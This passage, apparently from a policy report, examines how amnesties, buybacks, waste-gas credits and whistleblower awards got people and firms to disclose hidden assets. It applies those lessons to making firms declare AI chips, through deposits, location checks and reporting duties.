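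Colombia announced in advance that its penalty on disclosed wealth would rise from 10% in 2015 to 11.5% in 2016 and 13% in 2017. Even so, most people who disclosed did so in 2017, the final year. Penalties came to about 12.2% of everything disclosed, so about half of the wealth, or more, was disclosed at the 13% rate.

The discount for disclosing early was too small to matter much. An owner of $1 million could pay $100,000 in 2015 or wait and perhaps pay $115,000 in 2016. Waiting was cheaper on average if they thought they were less than 87% likely to end up disclosing anyway. They also had little to fear from the scheme itself while it was open, because the 200% penalty applied only after 2018.

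They probably weren't waiting for a better price, since they knew that the price would rise. A timeline in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*, by Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, shows how the risks of hiding wealth grew during those years, with the Panama leak, an information treaty with Panama and then a law that made tax evasion a crime. Most people came forward after that law and before the offer closed. In Norway, where the offer had no closing date and so no next round to wait for, people also came forward when the chance of detection rose.

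This supports the usual answer to the worry about repeated amnesties, that a government should hold one, say it is the last, and tighten enforcement at the same time. Norway's experience suggests that enforcement matters more than the deadline. In the Colorado laboratory experiment, too, people became more honest after an amnesty only when tougher enforcement came with it.

A government can't easily prove that an amnesty is the last. Colombia had tried to offer leniency in 2012 and 2013, but its Constitutional Court blocked both attempts as too generous. A court that limits amnesties may do more to make people believe in a deadline than a minister's promise. Argentina has had more than one amnesty, and people still disclosed very large sums, as the title of Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo's *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (2025) indicates. Some of that money may have stayed hidden until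 then because people expected another chance.

People who come forward seem to stay honest for at least a few years. In Norway, Alstadsæter and colleagues found that disclosers paid about 30% more tax, with no clear decline over the next four years. They brought much of their money home, although the offer didn't require it, and they didn't switch to legal ways of avoiding tax. Colombian disclosers reported 49% more wealth than others three years after first coming forward. But these results don't measure how an amnesty affects people who never used it, including those who now expect another one.

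### A permanent discount for polluters

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for firms that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a firm can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was if it finds the violation through a systematic check of its own, reports it within 21 days, and corrects it, usually within 60. A firm that meets the other conditions but didn't find the violation through a systematic check gets 75% off that part.

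The EPA can still take back whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by delaying the purchase of a filter. This answers much of the objection that discounts reward violators. The policy also excludes repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, and those that firms report only once the government suspects them.

Firms have used the policy at thousands of facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve reporting requirements than emissions.

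The exclusions explain some of this, but the way the discount works probably explains more. A firm that forgot to file a form gained almost nothing, so the discount removes nearly the whole penalty. A firm that saved $10 million by not installing equipment still owes the $10 million and may face lawsuits from its neighbours. It has far more to lose by disclosing, and the discount removes a smaller share of its penalty. The model with 100 firms also predicted that modest incentives bring in firms with little to hide.

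The threat of inspection also matters here. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement. A penalty discount for disclosure thus seems to complement inspections more than replace them, although in Kaplow and Shavell's model the discount is useful partly because it saves on inspections.

In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short examined what happened after firms disclosed. The firms' compliance improved even though the EPA shifted its attention away from them, which suggests they were not reporting a missing form to distract inspectors from something worse. Fewer inspections would by themselves uncover fewer violations, but the firms' environmental performance improved too. It is harder to say that disclosing caused the improvement, because a firm that has just hired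 a competent environmental manager will probably both report old violations and commit fewer new ones, and it might have done the second without any discount.

This means the regulator can use minor disclosures as a sign of which firms are checking themselves, but can't learn from them what the firms that disclose nothing have done.

### How much is still hidden

The $100 billion that Americans disclosed in 2009 was only about a tenth of the roughly $1,000 billion that American households are thought to have held offshore at the time. Some of that larger sum was already declared, so the share of hidden wealth disclosed was more than a tenth, but nobody knows how much more.

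Researchers can't count the remainder directly. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) began with people in Scandinavia whom leaks or amnesties had exposed. The richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the wealth uncovered this way. The paper then applied the same distribution to an estimate of all the wealth that Scandinavians held offshore. This assumes that the people exposed were similar to those who weren't, but people who confess may well differ from people who don't.

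The Norwegian study tested this in part by reweighting the disclosers to resemble people exposed by a leak from a Swiss bank, which barely changed the results. But customers of one Swiss bank may not resemble people who use shell companies in Panama. *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality*, a study of more than 28,000 Dutch evaders, found that the pattern varied with the country where they hid their money, and warned against projecting from detected to undetected evasion. Baselgia found that evasion in Switzerland was spread much more evenly across the population than in other countries.

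Even the amount a policy revealed can be uncertain, because researchers have to estimate how many people would have come forward without it. An earlier draft of the Swiss study, Baselgia (2023), put the wealth disclosed because of automatic exchange at 35.2 billion francs. The 2025 version raised the estimate by a fifth.

South Africa is a rare case where estimates of total offshore wealth can be checked. Before banks began reporting, researchers had inferred the country's offshore wealth from international financial statistics. Banks then reported $80 billion to $85 billion, about 20% of GDP and almost twice the earlier estimates. If the estimate of American offshore wealth were too low by the same factor, the accounts disclosed in 2009 would be about a twentieth of the total instead of a tenth.

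## Official records: payments for guns, gases and tips

The amnesties for hidden wealth charged people who came forward less than the usual penalty, but most still had to pay something. Some governments have instead paid the holder, or paid someone else to inform on the holder. They have paid for guns, the destruction of an industrial gas and tips about financial fraud, and the amount they paid affected who came forward and what they brought.

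### Australia's compulsory buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's police ministers agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to pay owners who surrendered them during a 12-month amnesty. Apart from a few exempt groups, such as pest controllers, anyone who kept a banned gun after the amnesty would be breaking the law and face a penalty.

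Officials based the prices on advertisements in gun magazines, importers' price lists and advice from dealers. They used one national list so that owners wouldn't take their guns to whichever state paid most. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received A$304 million, or roughly A$475 per gun. Running the scheme cost about A$57 million more.

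Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was. Some states had no gun register, and officials' combined guess was 1.5 million banned guns, which would mean owners kept more than half. New Zealand had the same problem with a similar scheme in 2019. Police had estimated that the country had between 55,000 and 240,000 of the banned guns, and owners had handed in or modified 61,332 by February 2020, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). That was either nearly all of the guns or only about a quarter of them, depending on which estimate was right.

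The Australian payments also led owners to hand in weapons that nobody had planned to buy, including machine guns, grenade launchers and cannon, which state laws had already banned. The office running the scheme told the states that the national government would refund them for these weapons too, although the law covered only the newly banned ones. All but two states paid for them. The Northern Territory spent A$460,000 on 22 aircraft cannon, and one Tasmanian dealer received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The Australian National Audit Office estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on weapons and parts outside the original law, which parliament later had to amend.

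The auditors treated this as a failure of planning. A regulator trying to find hidden items might instead see the machine guns as the scheme's best result, because their owners had the most reason to keep quiet. Paying for spare parts is harder to defend, because dealers could charge the government full retail price for stock that had just lost most of its customers. Officials later agreed to pay that price only for what they called commercial quantities, and scrap value for the rest.

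Australia began another buyback in November 2026, after two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. New South Wales now limits each person to four guns and pays up to A$1,000 for each one surrendered. In the first month, owners handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these make up about 1% of the state's 1.1 million guns, a total given in Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). The scheme pays licence holders for legal guns, so it mostly removes guns the police could already trace, and owners of illegal guns get no payment.

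### Voluntary buybacks in American cities

American cities that buy back guns usually don't ban any. An owner who doesn't sell keeps a lawful gun and faces no penalty, so the city has to offer more than the gun is worth to them.

*Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) traces gun buybacks to Baltimore in 1974. The city paid $50 per gun, asked no questions and collected about 13,500 guns. Some sellers said they feared someone would steal the gun or use it in anger, so the city may have paid them to hand over guns they already wanted to get rid of.

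When Baltimore's police commissioner asked for federal money to continue buying guns, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration refused. It warned that people would buy guns for less than $50 to sell to the police, and that the scheme would encourage the manufacture of more handguns. The warning describes the acquisition limit on payments, above which people buy or make the item to collect the payment.

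Most cities since then have stayed below the limit, typically paying between $25 and $450 per gun. But at those prices few people sell a gun they value. SBS's *Could a national gun buyback program reduce the 393 million guns* reports that nearly a quarter of the guns in Sacramento's 1993 buyback didn't work. In Seattle's 1992 buyback, the average seller was 51, whereas police disproportionately arrest people under 35 for gun crimes. As with the 100 firms that hid one unit each, the small payments mostly attracted people with little to lose by accepting them.

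Raising the payment would bring back the problem of people turning in new guns for profit. In 2021 a candidate for mayor of New York suggested increasing the city's payment from $200 to $2,000 per gun. That might tempt some owners who would never sell for $200, but many new handguns cost far less than $2,000, so a dealer could profit by turning in its whole stock.

The programmes have also been very small. Ferrazares and colleagues counted 339 buybacks between 1991 and 2015, and the median one collected 157 guns, or 4 for every 10,000 people in the county. The United States has about 1.2 guns per person, so at that rate a typical buyback removed about one in 3,000 of the county's guns.

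### Whether fewer people were shot

Ferrazares and colleagues compared crime before and after 94 of these buybacks, in 43 cities, with crime in places that had not held one. They found no fall in gun crime. In the 2025 journal version, they can rule out a fall of more than 1.2% over the following year. In the earlier version, they found a rise of about 7% in the first two months, but a more cautious statistical test suggests this could be chance.

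This is good evidence against the buybacks that cities held, but weaker evidence against buying guns in general, because a programme that removes one gun in 3,000 could hardly cut gun crime by 1%. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, likewise warns that studies could miss real effects when owners hand in so few guns. A 2006 buyback in Boston took guns only from city residents and concentrated on high-crime areas. Shootings in the city fell by 30% over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence.

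Australia removed about a fifth of all its privately owned guns, so an effect there should be easier to find. Gun deaths fell by about 3% a year before the ban and about 5% a year afterwards, according to Macquarie University. The fall in gun suicides sped up significantly, but the change in gun homicides could have been chance. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* uses the same data to look for sudden breaks in the trend and finds no large effect on gun suicides or gun homicides. *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a research review by Ramchand and Saunders, concludes that the evidence is strongest for fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

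It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the buyback, because the same agreement brought in gun registration, a 28-day wait before a purchase and a rule that buyers must show a legitimate need. One study tried to isolate the buyback's effect by comparing states, and found that gun suicides fell much more where owners gave up more guns. But other researchers found similar patterns in deaths that didn't involve guns. The ban probably mattered a great deal, since an Australian who sold a self-loading rifle couldn't lawfully replace it, whereas an American could spend the city's money on a better gun.

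### Carbon credits for a waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant called HCFC-22. Under the carbon accounting rules of the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. The projects could sell these credits to richer countries that had promised to cut emissions. A factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 instead of releasing it could earn 11,700 credits.

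Burning the gas costs very little by comparison. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* relays a 2006 New York Times report about a planned incinerator in the Chinese city of Quzhou, which would cost $5 million to build and earn about $500 million in credits. The gap was this wide because the price of a credit depended on what it cost to cut emissions elsewhere, for example at a European power station, and had nothing to do with the price of an incinerator. At one point, 19 HFC-23 projects accounted for half of all the credits, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*

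We can compare the payment with the acquisition limit using illustrative figures. Suppose a credit sells for $10, so a factory earns $117,000 for destroying a tonne of HFC-23. If every 100 tonnes of refrigerant yield 3 tonnes of the waste gas, the factory has to make about 33 more tonnes of refrigerant to get one more tonne of gas. At $2,000 a tonne, that costs about $67,000. The factory could throw away all the extra refrigerant and still gain about $50,000, less the small cost of burning the gas. If it can sell the refrigerant for what it cost to make, the extra gas costs almost nothing. It could also run the process less efficiently to get more waste gas from the same amount of refrigerant.

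The rules capped the amount of gas for which each factory could claim credits. A factory run only for profit should therefore produce gas up to the cap and then stop, and it should produce less in periods when it couldn't claim credits.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found, using data from the registered projects, that factories made significantly less HFC-23, a waste gas, when they couldn't earn credits for it. Their total refrigerant output seemed to depend mainly on the credit rules. The environmental campaign group EIA (2010) reports a similar pattern from the factories' own filings. At several factories, yearly refrigerant production matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas before the credits it had been lower or more variable. Two factories produced less waste gas in periods without credits than when credits were available.

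Growing demand for refrigerant could explain why a factory expanded, but not why its output would settle at the credit limit. The net damage to the climate is less certain. Some other rules were strict, so factories also destroyed some gas without receiving credits, which may have offset much of the overpayment.

Inspectors could measure how much gas went into the incinerator, but not how much the factory would have made without the payment. Similarly, a government that bought up AI chips could verify every chip it received, but it wouldn't know how many of them the sellers had bought just to resell.

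Critics suggested two ways to repair the scheme. Schneider proposed a stricter benchmark for how much waste gas counts as normal, so that a factory would earn nothing for the excess. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* proposed paying every factory the actual cost of controlling the gas. A factory that recovers only its costs makes no profit from creating more gas, so this would respect the limit. Paying actual costs works for incinerators because an engineer can check what they cost, but nobody can check a firm's disclosure cost.

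Governments came to rely less on payment. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. In 2016, countries agreed to amend the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, to require that they destroy the gas as far as practicable. This duty gives factories no reason to make extra gas, but someone has to check that they are running their incinerators.

### Paying the employee instead of the firm

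The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people who report violations by others. Under a 2010 law, the informant must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. When the award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% unless the informant took part in the violation, waited too long to report it or interfered with the firm's internal reporting system. Violators' penalties finance the fund that pays the awards.

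An award of this kind affects the firm through p. In the earlier example, 100 firms have disclosure costs spread between $0 and $100, the fine is $100, and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a hidden unit. Suppose ten employees at each firm know about the unit, and each independently has some chance of reporting it.

| Chance that each employee reports | Chance that the unit is found | Firms that disclose, out of 100 |
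|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 |
| 1% | 14% | 16 |
| 2% | 22% | 29 |
| 5% | 43% | 76 |

To get 76 firms to disclose by paying them, the government would have to offer about $67 each, or $5,100 in all. With awards, it pays only the employees who expose firms that don't disclose, and the fines cover the cost. A firm also can't earn money by acquiring more chips, as it might if it received the payment itself.

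A firm could try to pay employees more than the award to stay quiet. If the fine is $10 million and the award is 30%, an employee can collect $3 million by reporting, and the firm would rather pay that employee $4 million than lose $10 million. The same kind of bargain can defeat a receipt lottery. But if ten employees know, the firm has to offer each of them at least $3 million, or $30 million in total, and any of them could take the money and report anyway. Letting fewer people know is more practical, and it is easier for a firm that has copied a file than for one that has to power, cool and repair thousands of chips.

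In theory, an informant could also create a violation in order to report it. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by the think tank IAPS supporting a bill to pay similar awards for reports of chip smuggling, considers this highly unlikely because the awards come only from penalties collected from the wrongdoer. Two accomplices would therefore lose money by staging a crime and sharing the award, since the fine would exceed what they got back, but an informant could still profit by luring someone else into a crime. In the cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, players formed cartels in order to betray their partners, even though the reward came from the partner's fine. A real employee would find it harder to arrange a securities fraud than the students did to agree on a price, and would risk prosecution.

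### What the SEC got for its money

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. Awards are 10% to 30% of the money collected, so $60 million in awards would correspond to $200 million to $600 million in penalties. IAPS reports that the programme has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade.

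Those penalties overstate how much the tips added, because the SEC also pays people who help with investigations it has already opened. In one 2025 case that the SEC already knew about, an informant saved staff a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions and identifying witnesses. The informant received nothing, at least at first, because the SEC had collected no money from the violator. An award that depends on collection is worth little to someone who reports a firm that has gone bankrupt or moved its assets abroad.

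Few studies compare similar violations with and without an award on offer, which would be the best evidence on whether awards improve detection. IAPS calls the programme's effect on violations "understudied", but says existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. IAPS supports a similar programme for chips, so its summary may lean towards favourable findings. The evidence is at least consistent with what the formal model predicts when p rises.

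The programme attracts weak claims. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC refused awards to 275 people in 2025, some of whom had sent information that its staff never used. The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year. Weak tips and claims take up staff time, but they have probably done little harm to innocent firms, since informants must swear that their information is true and the SEC reviews a tip before acting on it.

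A large award might also tempt an employee to wait while a violation grows, since a bigger fine means a bigger award. The SEC can cut the award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025.

An informant also has to believe that the agency will pay. Awards fell to about $60 million in 2025 from $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency then refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the next fiscal year. Payments later picked up, and by August 2026 the yearly total was slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was at a record low (Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Yearly totals depend on the size of a few big cases and on how much enforcement the agency does,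 and it lost 17% of its staff in 2025. Whatever the cause, a lower average may still discourage an employee who is deciding whether to risk a career.

### Paying people for what they already owe

Many people object to paying someone to do what the law already requires. In 1996, Australians who had illegally kept machine guns could sell them to the government, while those who had obeyed the earlier ban had nothing to sell. If governments make such payments regularly, people may keep banned things and wait for an offer, as some owners of offshore accounts seem to have done.

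As an alternative, the audit office suggested letting owners surrender illegal weapons without punishment or payment. Australia already had this policy for guns that the new law didn't ban, and some people handed those in without payment. It is less clear whether owners of machine guns would have done the same. South Australia and Western Australia did not pay for weapons that were already illegal, so a careful comparison of what each state collected could show how much the money mattered. The payments the auditors questioned came to about 2.5% of all the compensation, which seems a tolerable price for taking grenade launchers out of people's homes, provided the government does it only once.

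The fairness objection is stronger against the HFC-23 credits, because a factory could receive a hundred times the cost of its incinerator. The credits also gave governments a reason not to require factories to burn the gas. They were available only for reductions that would not have happened otherwise, so a legal requirement would have put them at risk. At Quzhou, a Chinese government energy fund was due to receive part of the profit. Any payment for disclosing chips could have a similar effect if officials or firms came to depend on it and resisted a law that required disclosure without payment.

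Payment could also weaken people's sense of duty, so that employees who once reported out of conscience start to ask what they will get. The evidence from the SEC's programme points mildly the other way. Three-quarters of its informants in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their firm, according to IAPS. But the SEC may pay more to people who do this, so the figure could reflect the incentive as much as loyalty. In the cartel experiment, adding a reward to leniency led to many more reports, so the money attracted more people than it put off. But the players had no duty to report, and neither result shows how years of paid reporting affect an employee's conscience.

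Payment may also let people act on a sense of duty they already have. The SEC notes that some of the people who shared a $12 million award in 2025 suffered hardship because they reported. An employee who expects to lose a job and struggle to find another has a disclosure cost too, and an award can cover it. Paying the employee is easier to defend than paying the firm, since the employee usually didn't create the problem.

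The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them. Refusing to pay anyone who was involved would be fairer, but some of the people who know most about what the firm has hidden would then stay silent.

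## Chip counts and estimates: getting firms to declare compute

A regulator deciding how to get firms to declare their chips needs to know how many it could find without the firms' help. Chips are in some ways easier to find than guns or offshore accounts, because few companies make them and the largest sites that house them are visible in satellite images.

### What outsiders can count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) brings together the public estimates. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Its counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and owners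 it can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

A regulator that knows who owns a chip still has to find it. The data centres that Epoch has located hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so firms aren't necessarily hiding the other 85%. An agency that could demand sales invoices and electricity records would surely find more. The totals also go out of date quickly as manufacturers ship more chips.

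Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but they may miss smaller ones. The evidence for this limit is thin, because it comes from a single classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites, since a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

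Including smaller sites also greatly increases the number to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. A team that inspected 300 sites a year could visit all the large ones in one to five years, but would need 33 to 100 years to visit every site above a tenth of a megawatt.

The firm with 3,000 chips in a rented building would use about 3 megawatts there, too little for satellites to find the site reliably.

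### Which method suits which site

The detection probability p therefore depends heavily on the size of the site. Nobody has measured p, so the probabilities in the table are assumptions, as are the disclosure cost of $2,000 a chip and the fine of $20,000 a chip. The probability for the largest sites is only 50% because somebody who sees the building must still discover that the chips inside are missing from the firm's declaration, and prove it.

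| Chips at the site (H100s) | Power | Assumed chance of detection | What gets an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 50% | Fine alone; a tax of up to $18,000 a chip is possible |
| 3,000 | 3 MW | 10% | Fine alone, just; a tax of up to about $220 a chip |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 5% | A payment or deposit of at least $900 a chip |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1% | A payment or deposit of at least $1,780 a chip |

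*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) values a cluster of 100,000 H100s at around $2.5 billion, or about $25,000 per chip. At the largest sites, the maximum tax is most of that price, so the risk of concealment would hardly limit any realistic tax. At the 3,000-chip site, even a tax of 1% of the price would exceed the maximum.

These results depend on a fine that no current law imposes. New York or Illinois might fine a firm about $333 a chip. At that rate, even a firm with a 50% chance of being caught would report only if somebody paid it about $830 a chip.

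A tax that works only at large sites would also encourage firms to build small ones. Spreading chips out makes training harder, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Partly for this reason, they advise governments to track chips instead of trying to find secret data centres.

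Payments for small holdings can also exceed the acquisition limit, a problem that a deposit avoids. For example, if a firm loses only $500 by reselling a chip, a payment of $900 is too high.

### A deposit on new chips

The seller can't know whether a chip will end up in a huge data centre or a rented room, so every chip has to carry the same deposit. If disclosing a chip costs a firm $2,000, a $2,000 deposit is enough to get the firm to disclose it, even if the regulator has no chance of finding it. A government should probably charge more, because some firms have more to lose by disclosing. Suppose it charges $5,000, a fifth of the chip's price, and returns $1,000 after each of five yearly proofs of location.

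A firm that buys 10,000 chips pays the manufacturer $250 million for them and another $50 million in deposits. The manufacturer records the serial numbers and passes the deposits to the government. Each year the firm shows where its chips are, through an inspection or an electronic check, and gets back $1,000 per chip.

If the firm shows all 10,000 chips, it gets back $10 million a year. If it shows only 7,000, it gets back $7 million a year, or $15 million less over the five years. Hiding the other 3,000 saves it $6 million in disclosure costs, so it does better to show them, even if it is certain no inspector would find them.

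The unclaimed refunds would also tell the regulator which 3,000 serial numbers to look for.

The firm has less to lose each year as the government refunds part of its deposit. After the third proof, the government holds only $2,000 a chip, so the firm would lose $6 million if the 3,000 chips then disappeared. The government could keep the whole deposit until the fifth year, but at 8% simple interest this would raise an honest buyer's cost of tying up the money from about $1,200 a chip to $2,000. Paying interest on refunded deposits would remove this cost for honest firms and give nothing to firms that forfeit their deposits. Alternatively, an insurer could guarantee the deposit in place of cash. It would then owe the government money for every missing chip, so it would have its own reason to check where the chips were.

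**Chips already sold.** The 20.2 million chips already in use carry no deposit. Giving their owners $5,000 per chip would cost about $101 billion and have the usual problems of payments. It would be cheaper to give owners a few months to register old chips without penalty, then fine those who hadn't. The tax amnesties suggest that this would work only if owners expected the regulator to find unregistered chips afterwards. Epoch has traced 78% of chips to their owners without any legal powers, so a regulator with access to sales records would know whom to ask about most of them. The rest would remain a serious gap for several years, until newer chips made them less useful.

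**Resale.** A firm could falsely claim to have sold the missing chips, much as firms in Ecuador claimed costs that nobody could check. The rules could leave the deposit in the seller's name until the buyer has shown the chip to the regulator. If $3,000 of the deposit has not yet been refunded, the buyer would pay the seller that amount on top of the chip's price and collect the later refunds. If the buyer never registers the chip, the seller would get no more refunds, so it has a reason to choose buyers carefully. An owner who scraps a chip would get the rest of the deposit back by handing the chip in.

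**Purchases abroad.** A deposit collected at the border would miss chips that a firm buys and keeps in another country. Collecting it from manufacturers would cover every chip they sell. The industry is concentrated enough for this, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. But foreign governments might object to their companies leaving deposits with another state, and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would not be covered.

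A deposit is especially useful against sellers a government can't fine. Suppose a reseller can get $10,000 above the normal price by selling a chip to a country where that chip is banned. If the reseller faces a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 fine, its expected loss is $5,000. Losing a $5,000 deposit as well would make the sale just break even. If the government can't fine the reseller, the deposit has to be $10,000.

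Even the factory's records can list the wrong buyer. IAPS reports that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get around US sanctions and obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, and these were enough to make over a million AI processors. Nobody noticed until an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. With a deposit on every processor, the buyers would have had to show where the chips were or lose the money, and a million unclaimed refunds might have exposed the scheme sooner. But a buyer that badly wants chips may be willing to lose the deposit.

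### Proving where a chip is

Firms can prove a chip's location each year without a visit. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the chip, or a second processor beside it, answers messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

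The method probably reveals less of a firm's confidential information than an inspection does, because it shows only the chip's general location and nobody has to enter the building. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and the method's main weakness is that someone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that chips need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if firms let them in.

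In the United States, chip location checks moved from proposal to company practice in late 2026, but only for some chips abroad. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require customers outside the country that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track where processors are for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

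The Chip Security Act would turn this into a legal duty. It would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of location tracking or inventory monitoring. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still have to pass. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes an earlier committee version that would also make chip manufacturers share credible information about diverted chips. That would create a second record with little extra effort, since manufacturers learn about their chips through repairs and support requests.

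Trade groups object that the chip measures would give Chinese competitors more of the world market, and executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*). Some buyers may refuse chips that report to an American company. Nvidia's decision to require tracking makes it harder to argue that tracking can't be done, but it doesn't show that the software would work against a buyer determined to evade it.

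Another new rule depends on information that satellites can't provide. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for chip exports to data centres that could supply substantial computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Without further approval, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data centre or across linked ones, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which draw less than a megawatt. Even at a large data centre, a satellite couldn't show how many chips are rented to a Chinese customer. The Commerce Department will have to learn this from the data centre's records or from someone who works there.

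The rule also gives some firms an incentive to report. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, may qualify for an exemption if they meet reporting and due-diligence conditions. But the exemption gives other firms a reason to describe their systems as recommenders, so its value depends on whether officials can tell which ones are.

None of these measures would expose 3,000 undeclared chips in a rented building in the United States, because they all concern chips abroad.

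### Duties to report computing power

The US government once asked firms directly how much computing power they had. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Developers had to report on models they had trained or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

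The order set the threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations a second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 at the precision commonly used in training, so a cluster needed around 100,000 of them to qualify. Satellites can reliably detect clusters a tenth that size, so the duty to report clusters applied mainly to sites that outsiders could already find, and the firm with 10,000 chips would have had no cluster to report.

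In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required them to cover activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule became final. Firms that had reported their clusters in 2024 had given the government information that a later administration could still use, while firms that had not reported no longer had to. If a future government brings back the duty, firms may be less willing to report early.

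The EU still has a reporting duty, but it covers models rather than chips. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The act's preamble notes that developers have to set aside computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Crossing it brings further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, which make disclosure more burdensome. Developers near the threshold may therefore choose counting methods that keep them below it, as taxpayers in Colombia clustered below the wealth tax thresholds.

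Checking a declared training run requires a count of the developer's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A firm with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year, so it has to account for about 92% of them to show that it did no such run.

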